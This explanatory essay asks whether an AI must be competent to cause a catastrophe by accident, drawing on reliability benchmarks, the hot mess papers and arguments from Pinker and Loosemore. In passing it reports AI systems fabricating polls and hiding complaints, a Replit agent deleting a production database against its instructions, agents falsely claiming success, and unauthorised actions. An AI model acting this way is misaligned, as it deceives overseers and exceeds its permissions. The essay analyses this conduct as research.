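# Does an AI have to be competent to cause a catastrophe? The argument, and the reply that accident risk peaks at middling reliability

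## What does it mean to say that an AI catastrophe requires competence?

The competence argument is that any AI system able to cause a catastrophe would be too competent to cause one by mistake. On this view, a system that makes stupid mistakes could never do that much harm, either because it lacks the skill or because nobody would put it in charge of anything important. The dangerous-middle reply is that accident risk is highest for systems reliable enough for people to trust but not reliable enough to deserve that trust. People check such a system less, give it more to do, and eventually miss one of its remaining errors.

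In this dispute, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of a country or of civilisation, and a blunder is a harmful error that serves neither the system's goal nor its user's. *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates on a small scale the reply that accident risk peaks at middling reliability. In its example, a robotic car that decides correctly 99.99 per cent of the time is more dangerous than one that does so 99 per cent of the time, because the driver of the more reliable car stops paying attention.

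In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. They left accidents out of scope because they judged severe harm from an AI's mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from malicious users or from systems with the wrong goals. If they are wrong, accidents are getting too little attention.

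### Capability, reliability and authority

"Competence" can refer loosely to capability, reliability or authority. Suppose a hospital hires a network engineer who can repair faults that defeat everyone else on the staff. Her capability is how hard a task she can do at her best. She also mistypes about one command in five hundred. Her reliability is how often she does a task correctly, measured by her error rate per decision. On her first morning, the hospital gives her the administrator password to every machine in the building and tells her she can use it without asking. Her authority is what she may do without another person's approval, and how much depends on what she does.

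If her password only gave her access to a test machine, a mistyped command would waste an afternoon of her time. With the password she has, the same mistake could close the operating theatres, even though her skill and error rate are no different.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) draws a similar comparison with human organisations, where a person may be fully able to do a job and still need approval before doing it. It grades each AI agent (a system that takes actions, where a plain chatbot only answers) on two five-level scales, one for what the agent can do and one for how much the company allows it to do. The second scale runs from "hands on", where a person calls the agent for a single bounded task, to "mind off", where people set policies and the agent acts within them without step-by-step supervision. An agent's capability limits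 how much autonomy it can be given, and the company chooses the level within that limit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also treats autonomy as the designer's choice. A designer can require a strong agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

Authority also depends on whether anyone can undo the result. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process with a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository. The repository keeps earlier versions, so a person can reverse the coding agent's changes the next day.

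Capability and reliability are harder to separate, because an ordinary test score mixes them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separated them by running every task five times. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistance and airline customer service tasks. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run under the same conditions. Accuracy rose a good deal across these releases, but reliability rose only a little.

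Their notion of reliability includes an agent's error rate, whether it copes with a reworded request, and whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. They give the example of an agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Its users can learn to avoid giving it the tasks it fails on if those are always the same, but not if any task may fail on any day. The authors grant that the distinction between capability and reliability disappears for a system that never fails.

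How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much authority it has. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. For comparison, they cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Hot Mess of AI* that people tend to entrust AI with more general and more consequential tasks as it becomes more capable. One of the main points in dispute is whether people also wait for AI to become reliable before giving it such tasks.

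### Blunders, misuse and wrong goals

AI can cause harm without blundering. Shah and colleagues classify the harms partly by who, if anyone, intends or knows of them. A hacker using an AI system to attack critical infrastructure is an example of misuse. Misalignment is their term for an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. In one of their examples, a system helping to plan a new city knows that most people would dislike its plan, so it fabricates polls in the plan's favour and hides the complaints. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Their fourth group, structural risks, covers harms that build up slowly among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

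Only the power-grid case is a blunder. The city planner is doing well at something it should not be doing.

The border is not always clear. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. They count harm as misalignment if the reason for it lay anywhere in the AI system or its training, and as a "mistake" only if it came from outside circumstances, such as when an AI tells a joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral. A model that misreads a dial because of a quirk in its training could therefore count as misaligned under their definition, but the misreading would still be a blunder as defined above, since it serves nobody's goal.

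Hägele and colleagues offer another, statistical way to draw the line. They ask whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. They measure the second tendency as the share of a model's error that comes from random variation between attempts, rather than from making the same error every time. Random variation does produce blunders, but a blunder can also be consistent, as when a system reads every pressure gauge in the wrong unit.

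Some cases can't be classified without more detail. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker mentions a scenario in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. The AI blundered if it misjudged the river, but it competently pursued a bad goal if it judged the river correctly and gave no weight to the town. Published lists of risks can blur this difference. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts reliability problems and loss of control under one heading, malfunctions, in the list reproduced in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

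The competence argument, in the form discussed here, is only about blunders. Someone who accepts it may still fear misuse, or an AI that skillfully pursues the wrong goal, and greater competence makes both of these dangers worse.

### The scale of harm

Accidents differ enormously in size, and people on both sides of the dispute are apt to argue from one size to another. Four levels are enough to keep them apart:

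- One firm. In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, although its instructions forbade it. Rabanser and colleagues cite this among several recent failures.
- One industry. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices on US markets plunged and recovered within minutes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, note that automated high-frequency trading probably played a part.
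- One country. The power-grid agent would reach this level if its error spread from one burnt-out line to a national blackout lasting weeks.
- Civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They allow that a company big enough to deploy such an agent might take civilisation down with it.

Only the last two levels count as catastrophe. Evidence from the first two bears on them, but it does not settle much.

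One reason is that recovery usually depends on outside help. A firm can restore its database from a backup or buy help from other firms. After the Flash Crash, regulators brought in new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A country hit by disaster can call on its neighbours. Civilisation as a whole has nobody outside it to help, so quick recoveries by firms, markets and countries are poor evidence about whether it would recover.

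People also take more precautions when the stakes are higher. They guard a nuclear reactor more carefully than a customer-service chatbot, so a long list of chatbot failures may exaggerate, rather than understate, the danger from systems that could hurt a country.

Small AI blunders are common, but none has yet caused a catastrophe. This record would be reassuring if many AI systems had had the authority to cause one. If few have, we would expect roughly the same record whichever side is right.

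Even among the worst outcomes, a finding about one may not apply to another. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how a small team examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. They concluded that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident. But they had deliberately counted only extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. They estimated that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Such a war would still be a catastrophe, and the team's conclusion about extinction does not establish whether one could start by accident.

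### The argument and its three versions

Written out as premises, the competence argument is short:

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it is highly competent.
2. A highly competent AI system does not make catastrophic blunders.
3. Therefore no AI system will cause a catastrophe by blunder.

The conclusion follows, provided that "competent" means the same thing in both premises. It is easy to read the word as capability in premise 1, where the thought is that large effects take great ability, and as reliability in premise 2, where the thought is that good systems seldom slip. Defenders of the argument need some connection between the two, and they have offered three:

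- On the conceptual version, intelligence includes not blundering, so a system both brilliant and prone to elementary mistakes is close to a contradiction in terms. This is Pinker's ground for calling such disaster stories "self-refuting" in Popular Science.
- On the causal version, harm on the scale of a country or of civilisation takes skilled planning, so nobody and nothing causes it by a slip. Vermeer's conclusion in Scientific American is a claim of this type about extinction.
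- On the selection version, systems that blunder are never given power, because they fail at less important work first. Narayanan and Kapoor reason this way in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay about systems that misread commands.

The conceptual version is about the nature of intelligence, the causal version about how large harms come about, and the selection version about how organisations that adopt AI behave. Any of them could be true while the others are false. If the causal version is true, it is enough by itself to support the argument, since a blunder is by definition not a plan. The conceptual version supports only premise 2. Premise 1 needs a separate defence, because a stupid system in control of the right switch might still do enormous damage. The selection version addresses that case, assuming people control who or what gets access to the switch.

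Writers combine the causal and selection arguments, sometimes to support another conclusion. In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one commenter proposes a "general competence factor", which is intelligence multiplied by coherence. The commenter argues that AI systems low in coherence would struggle both to take over the world and to compete in the marketplace with more coherent ones. The first claim is causal and the second is about selection, but the commenter is defending the usual worry about wrong goals, not dismissing accidents.

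### What each side would have to show

Few careful writers defend the literal version of the competence argument, which allows no exceptions and would be refuted by a single credible route from blunder to catastrophe. Shah and colleagues call it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm, because there are few settings in which a small number of actions could do so much damage without an adversary involved. They add that defences against adversaries should also stop accidents, and that safety engineering already keeps severe accidents rare in settings where accidents are the concern, such as heavy industry.

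They also name two exceptions. An AI doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Military competition might also push governments to deploy AI despite the risks. So the claim to test is that catastrophe by blunder is very unlikely, except perhaps in a few areas that people could identify in advance.

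Each version of the claim needs different evidence. The conceptual version needs evidence that error rates actually fall close to zero as capability rises, since a definition of intelligence cannot stop a machine from failing. The causal version needs evidence that a small error cannot spread through connected systems until it affects a whole country. The selection version needs evidence that tests on minor work reveal the errors that matter in major work, and that organisations wait for the results before they hand over authority.

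One plausible accident of sufficient size would defeat the competence argument, but it wouldn't show that risk is highest at middling reliability, as the dangerous-middle reply claims. Defenders of that reply have to show that, over some range of improvement, people become less vigilant faster than the machine gets better. If errors become ten times rarer while the machine's authority stays the same, people are worse off only if the miss rate, the share of errors that human overseers fail to catch in time, grows more than tenfold. Defenders must then show how this could lead to harm at the level of a country, because an inattentive driver endangers only a handful of people.

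Both sides could also be wrong. Accident risk might fall steadily as systems become more reliable, with no peak in the middle, and still be too high for a system that controls a country's power supply.

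## Do systems blunder less as they become more capable?

The conceptual version of the competence argument holds that intelligence includes not blundering. Pinker gave the best-known statement of this view in a 2018 Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. If the view is right, error rates should fall close to zero as capability rises.

Pinker was answering stories in which a powerful AI takes an instruction to an absurd extreme. In one, an AI told to make paper clips turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paper clips. In another, an AI told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. He called these stories "self-refuting" because they require humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI brilliant enough to rewire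 brains and turn one element into another, yet stupid enough to cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

The first reason concerns human caution and belongs to the selection version. The second is the conceptual version. Pinker supports it by arguing that the ability to weigh conflicting goals is intelligence, so engineers could not build an intelligent system and forget to include it. He says the same of the ability to work out what a speaker means, and thinks a robot that hears "Grab the waiter" and lifts a man over its head belongs in a television comedy.

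Pinker was largely right about language. Modern chatbots rarely take an idiom literally, and they picked up this skill along with their other abilities. But in the same article he describes the AI systems of his day as idiot savants. One program that wrote captions for photographs described an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac. So he accepted that a machine can combine real skill with gross error, and his argument works only if that combination disappears before machines become powerful enough to do great harm.

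Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a very intelligent system would know about itself. In the scenario the title refers to, an AI drugs people for their own good, and its programmers protest that the plan violates everything they intended. The scenario requires the AI to reply that it doesn't care. Loosemore traces this reply to a hidden assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility: once the system's reasoning has produced a conclusion, no outside evidence can make the system doubt that reasoning.

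Loosemore thinks no intelligent system could hold to this doctrine, because the facts against it are too plain. Some of the system's concepts have vague boundaries, its knowledge goes out of date, and its probabilities contain errors. It also has to cut its searches short for lack of computing power, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. A superintelligent system would know all this, so it would take a horrified protest from its engineers as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. Loosemore even expects that a system designed with the doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

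### Understanding an instruction and being moved by it

Loosemore quotes the standard reply, from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that an AI has no sensible self, separate from its code, that could read the code as instructions, notice the programmers' mistakes and do what they meant. He thinks critics imagine such a ghost in the machine. If the code makes a system seek out smiling faces, learning that its programmers really wanted happy people doesn't give it a motive to make people happy.

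The programmers could add a rule that the system must check its plans with them. Yudkowsky replies that this rule may also go wrong, since the system might satisfy it most fully by altering the programmers' brains so that they approve. Loosemore finds this odd, because a system that must ask before acting would have to ask before altering anyone's brain.

People can understand what natural selection favoured without being motivated to pursue it. Selection shaped human desires by favouring people who left more descendants, but hardly any biology students respond to learning this by donating to sperm banks as often as they can.

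Pinker argues in his article that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, because "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". That premise also supports this reply, because if it is true, a machine could understand exactly what its user meant and still do something else.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees good goals, but it is weaker against the conceptual version, which is only about blunders.

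The reply is right that some failures that look like incompetence have another cause, which greater skill won't fix. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, in which case better aim would make it safer. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore them, and the child was wearing one. Better aim would then make it deadlier. The essay compares chatbots' invented facts to the second case, because training often rewards a confident guess and seldom rewards "I don't know".

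A reader commenting on the essay objects that, by this reasoning, almost any software bug would count as misalignment. For accident risk, whether such errors count as misalignment matters less than whether they go away as models become more capable. If training keeps rewarding confident guesses, a more capable model may guess right more often, but its wrong guesses will still sound confident.

### Can agents tell when they are wrong?

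Loosemore's argument is about fallibility, so it bears on blunders more directly than Pinker's does. But it works only if a system has more than a general awareness that it makes mistakes. A good engineer knows she makes mistakes, but she doesn't know which of today's decisions is one, and she has to act on her best judgement anyway. The programmers in Loosemore's story point out the error, but nobody does that in an accident that unfolds within seconds, so the system has to notice the error itself.

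Rabanser and colleagues measured this ability when they ran 15 models through their repeated tests. They asked each agent how confident it was about each task, then compared its answers with its results in two ways. Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80 per cent confidence succeeds about 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination measures how often an agent is more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. An agent that assigned its confidence at random would score 0.5 on discrimination.

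Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives calibration scores of 0.36 for the least accurate agent and 0.80 for the most accurate. Discrimination scores show no such improvement. None of the 15 agents scored above 0.75, and the most accurate scored 0.54. It could predict roughly how often it would fail, but it was hardly better than a coin toss at predicting which tasks it would fail, which Loosemore's self-doubting machine would need to do.

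The same data also measure harmful errors directly. For every task, a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rule, for instance by exposing personal data or taking an unauthorised action. The table lists four of the 15 agents, from least to most accurate. All scores except those in the first column run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Tasks completed | Same outcome on repeat runs | Discrimination | Share of tasks with no broken rule | Mildness of violations |
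|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The fourth column supports the conceptual version, since harmful errors become much rarer as capability rises. The weakest agent broke a rule in a third of its tasks and the strongest in about one in a hundred. But a company that gave the strongest agent 10,000 such tasks a day could still expect about a hundred violations daily. The remaining errors are not reliably milder either. The agent that completed 79.0 per cent of its tasks broke rules much less often than the weakest one, but its violations were nearly as serious. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation.

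The second column measures consistency, which for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, which is why the weakest agent in the table looks so consistent. Part of the dip in the middle therefore comes from the formula, since an agent that completes about half its tasks can vary the most from run to run.

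Even so, the Princeton team found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones from the same family on consistency. They suggest that a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task, so its runs differ more. They also found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still lowers performance. The most accurate agent lost about a tenth of its successes this way, but none when the testers made its tools fail. Pinker's claim that understanding a speaker is part of intelligence looks right on average, but a capable model's understanding can still depend on how the speaker phrases an instruction.

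The team's final round added newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which were all clearly more accurate than earlier models. They were slightly more reliable on the customer-service tasks, but on the general-assistance tasks GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's performance also varied considerably by task. Princeton's *Agent* page lists its accuracy as 79.5 per cent and its consistency as 0.84 on one of the two benchmarks, compared with 62.8 per cent and 0.61 on the other.

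Stronger models have appeared since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 per cent, up from 65.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still fails more than a quarter of the computer tasks, even though it solves nearly all of the mathematics problems.

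The two tests are not equally hard, and the computer tasks are long, taking Astra about 40 minutes each. But most people would have expected anyone who could do the mathematics to complete the computer tasks too. In people, brilliance in one field is a fair sign of basic competence in others, and Pinker's disbelief that an AI could be both brilliant and prone to blunders draws on that experience. That experience is a poor guide to machines, since Go programs far stronger than any human player have also had weaknesses that much weaker programs could find.

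### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein not only doubted that intelligence removes blunders but proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single, fixed set of goals explains their behaviour less well. He observed that people are the cleverest animals on the planet, yet they constantly change their aims and sabotage themselves. He called his proposal the hot mess theory of intelligence and used it to argue against the fear that a superintelligent AI would pursue one wrong goal with total dedication.

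To test it, he recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them drew up lists of machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions, with 60 entries in all. Five raters then ranked every entry by intelligence, and six others ranked every entry by coherence. None of the raters knew the hypothesis. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

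This is evidence about people's opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein presents it as a pilot study. His raters agreed well about intelligence but very poorly about coherence. He also suggests that a crow may only seem less coherent than a sea anemone, because it is cleverer and people understand fewer of its actions, which they then mistake for confusion.

Hägele and colleagues, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, replaced opinion with measurement in 2026. They asked each model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

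error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. They call the share that comes from scatter error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

with both totals taken over all the questions in a set. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors are pure scatter.

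Suppose two models read a pressure gauge whose true value is 100. The first always reports 110, so its bias is 10, its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 0. The second reports 90 half the time and 110 otherwise. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but each reading is 10 away from that average, so its variance is 100. Both have a squared error of 100, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has an error-incoherence of 1. An operator who notices the first model's fault can subtract 10 from every reading. She can average many readings from the second model, but she can't trust any single one.

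Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model gets better. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and an old model answers 102 or 114 equally often. Its average is 108, so its squared bias is 64, its variance is 36, its total error is 100 and its error-incoherence is 0.36. A new model answers 98 or 104 equally often, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 9 and its total error is 10. Total error has fallen to a tenth and variance to a quarter, but error-incoherence has risen to 0.9. Someone who saw only that rise would think the model had become more dangerous.

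### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software bugs to fix (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives.

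The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples and took three answers with each. They used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and told the leading models they could give a probability for every option, so that an uncertain model could spread its probability across the options instead of picking one at random. For the coding tasks, they compared which of the software's automatic tests passed in each run.

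Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, across all the tasks and all the leading models. Difficulty alone might have explained this, because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were markedly more erratic than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed flat or rose, and the rise was noisy. Both scatter and bias declined on the hardest questions, but scatter declined more slowly, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error.

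A toy experiment gave a cleaner result. The team trained small models, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

Averaging several answers can in principle reduce the scatter in a model's errors. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, while bias did not change. Larger reasoning budgets also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. But averaging works on answers to questions, and an agent that has already deleted a file or opened a valve usually cannot reverse the effects and try again.

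Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI systems' failures at complex tasks will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the errors that remain as systems become more capable will mostly be blunders, the opposite of what Pinker argues. Their evidence for this prediction is weaker than their evidence for the link between long reasoning and scattered errors.

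### Criticism and conflicting measurements

A critic who posts as RobertM made the broadest attack in a February 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The critic objected that the paper emphasised the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, although incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

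The post also criticizes the measure of incoherence. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent, though it almost never errs, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. Neither score shows what goals a model has. The small models in the toy experiment were biased because they lacked the ability to do better, not because they had the wrong goals.

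A member of the paper's team accepted some of this in a reply, conceding that the team had measured only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next, and that some of their writing had overstated what this implied for superintelligent systems. The current version of the paper says "error-incoherence" where an earlier one said "incoherence". The warning about shares applies fully to the competence argument, which is about how many blunders a system makes, not what fraction of its errors are erratic.

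*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* disputes the best-supported finding, that longer attempts scatter more widely. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the way the questions are built would produce this pattern whichever model answered them. The correlation would still hold, but it would be weak evidence about the models.

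A third post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the single score combines different faults. An agent may blunder by losing track of a warning it read thousands of words earlier, or by never looking for a warning it could have found by asking one question. It may also take everything into account and still choose badly because its values are wrong, which is not a blunder. The author expects the first fault to dominate in long tasks and proposes testing for it by repeating the warning just before the decision to see whether the error disappears. If it does, engineers could reduce such blunders without making the model more capable.

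Other measurements point to errors that repeat. In the data company Toloka's own tests of routine business tasks, the best model was reliable only 52 per cent of the time. Toloka's *Agents don’t have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* describes failures that were mostly stable: a second attempt produced the same wrong answer, rival companies' models failed the same tasks in the same way, and upgrading to a new version did not help. The agents reported success even when they had failed. They usually erred by doing too little, which is safer than doing too much.

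Auptim's *The Consistency Trap*, a second-hand account of the March 2026 study *Consistency Amplifies*, reports a similar pattern in software repair. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed a task, it failed the same way in all five runs 71 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, a much weaker model, failed in varied ways and succeeded on only about 4 per cent of tasks.

These results make it hard to believe that capable models fail mainly at random. They don't directly contradict Hägele and colleagues, who were mainly interested in trends, because an agent could repeat most of its errors and still become more erratic as its tasks grow longer. Whether errors are random or consistent is unimportant for the conceptual version of the argument, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to catch them. Running an agent twice will expose an erratic mistake, but a consistent mistake will appear both times and so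 look correct. A second opinion from another company's model also helps little if both models misunderstand the policy in the same way.

### The incompetence gap

All of these tests compare different models on the same tasks, but outside a laboratory the tasks change too. Once a hospital finds that its AI can schedule appointments without mistakes, it will try the AI on drug orders, where the AI may be no more reliable than it used to be at scheduling. Some writers call the distance between what a system attempts and what it can do reliably an "incompetence gap". A system can improve for years without closing this gap if the tasks that it or its users choose get harder just as fast.

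According to one argument, the gap will persist however intelligent machines become. Most practical skill comes from trying things, failing and adjusting. A newcomer can avoid much of the failure by reading about other people's attempts, but no such record exists for something entirely new. A superintelligent system that tried a new kind of physics experiment would therefore be a beginner at it, and its mistakes might kill people. On this view, greater intelligence adds a danger because it lets a system attempt larger things for the first time.

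One objection is that errors may almost vanish at extreme levels of intelligence. Existing records probably contain far more usable know-how than people have extracted from them, so a sufficiently intelligent system might need few new trials. It could also practise in simulation and make its mistakes there instead of in the real world. A model that treats a material as millions of identical atoms needs only the few numbers that describe one atom, whereas a model fitted directly to the material's behaviour may need many. The atomic model therefore requires less data and should be more accurate in conditions that nobody has observed. A system could use atoms to model molecules, molecules to model cells, and so on up to whole societies.

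Simulation may work well for a new alloy. It looks less promising for a power market or an international crisis, because each step up in scale from atoms requires more simplifications, any of which can introduce an error. The world would also contain other AI systems, and a system would more or less have to build a rival as intelligent as itself to simulate it fully.

Nobody can yet test what happens when systems become extremely capable. Even if the objection is correct, it applies only to systems that have reached that level.

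A more modest version of Pinker's claim, that capable systems make few elementary mistakes and err mainly on harder problems, survives the evidence. Human experts are like this. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 1993, contained a serious gap, but nobody took this as a sign that he might get simple algebra wrong. The comparison with machines is imperfect because their abilities are uneven, and a task that is hard for a model may look elementary to a person. The harm an error does also doesn't depend on how subtle the error is. Other mathematicians found the gap in Wiles's proof before anything depended on it, and he repaired it the following year. A system controlling a power grid may act on an equally subtle mistake before anyone can read its reasoning.

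## Can a system cause a catastrophe that it could not plan?

According to the causal version of the competence argument, harm on the scale of a country or civilisation requires skilled planning, so nobody will ever cause it by mistake. This could be true even if machines never stop making mistakes, as long as those mistakes stay small.

The argument is most convincing for attempts to take power from people who resist. A human or machine attempting this has to gather resources, hide its intentions and respond to its opponents' unexpected moves, perhaps for years. A system that loses track of its aim after a few hours, or has a different aim each time it runs, would fail early.

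Sohl-Dickstein (2023) made a similar argument when he proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He thought an AI that single-mindedly pursued the wrong goal could threaten humanity's existence, but he compared the risks from an incoherent AI to industrial accidents and misinformation. He also expected incoherence to be obvious throughout an AI's development, whereas a wrong goal might stay hidden until it was too late.

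He allowed that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the agent still becomes five times as effective.

In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the commenter who proposed the "general competence factor" suggested replacing "intelligence" in the classic arguments about AI risk with much the same product. The commenter thought the arguments would still hold, because developers who train an AI to do useful work are training it to be coherent as well as intelligent. Less coherent systems might not even do well in training, let alone win customers or take over the world.

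Developers do seem to want coherence. An agent that does brilliant work for an hour and then forgets the job is of little use to an employer. A reader of *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out how eager AI companies are to do well on a benchmark from the organisation METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

Customers will prefer the most coherent system on offer, but even that one may make plenty of mistakes. The commenter who proposed the general competence factor was planning for AI systems about as messy as people, at least at first. People have been coherent enough to conquer continents, but they have also had many accidents.

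### Humans and amoebas

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to Sohl-Dickstein by imagining how the argument would look to an amoeba. An amoeba can do very little, and nearly all of it serves survival and reproduction. People have far more complicated lives and constantly work against their own aims. Yet people kill amoebas all the time, by pouring bleach down a drain or spilling a cleaning product on the floor, so a powerful agent can harm a weaker one without being more coherent.

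Coherence is therefore not necessary for doing harm. Branwen notes that Sohl-Dickstein's raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet it passes laws that bind all of them. Coherence is not sufficient either, since a thermostat behaves very coherently but poses little danger.

Branwen thinks the argument would need a much weaker premise, that an incoherent agent does less harm than its power alone would suggest, and he doubts that even this would help. Anyone who relies on this premise has to say how fast incoherence must grow to cancel out the growth in power. Estimates of an agent's power may already account for its incoherence, since confusion reduces what it gets done, and in that case the premise adds almost nothing. Greater power also makes the worst errors worse, just as an insurer that sells more policies gets steadier results in percentage terms but faces a larger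 maximum loss.

The AI researcher Lauro Langosco made a similar point in the same discussion. He proposed asking how much a system influences its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. People may be incoherent, but they build roads and helicopters, which would hardly appear by chance. Langosco expected a system more capable than people in some field to avoid mistakes that a smart person would avoid in that field. He added that it might still blunder, by making more mistakes of one particular kind and compensating by being better at other things.

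The amoeba comparison refutes the claim that harm requires coherence, but it is weaker evidence that a blunder could be catastrophic. Someone who bleaches a drain has not blundered, because she wanted a clean drain and did not care about the amoebas. She is more like the AI with the wrong goals that people usually worry about. Spilling the bleach is a blunder, but it kills only the amoebas in the puddle and does not threaten amoebas as a whole.

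The brown tree snake is a better example of a large-scale accident, one that no one planned or gained from. It reached the Pacific island of Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably hidden in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds.

Both examples assume a great difference in power. People already had bleach and cargo ships, whereas an AI prone to blunders would still have to acquire its power. The causal version is probably right that it could not do so against determined resistance, but people might give it the power.

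### How a small error becomes a large harm

Anthropic's blog post about the work of Hägele and colleagues describes a hypothetical AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. The AI didn't have to seize the plant, because its operators had given it the controls, so a lapse of attention was enough to cause the meltdown. A system without authority of its own can also cause a catastrophe by misinforming the people who have it, as a nuclear early-warning system could with a false alarm.

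The faster a system acts, the more damage a lapse can do before anyone notices. If a clerk sends one wrong instruction a minute and her manager notices after an hour, there are 60 instructions to correct. A program that sends a thousand a second would have sent 3.6 million. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

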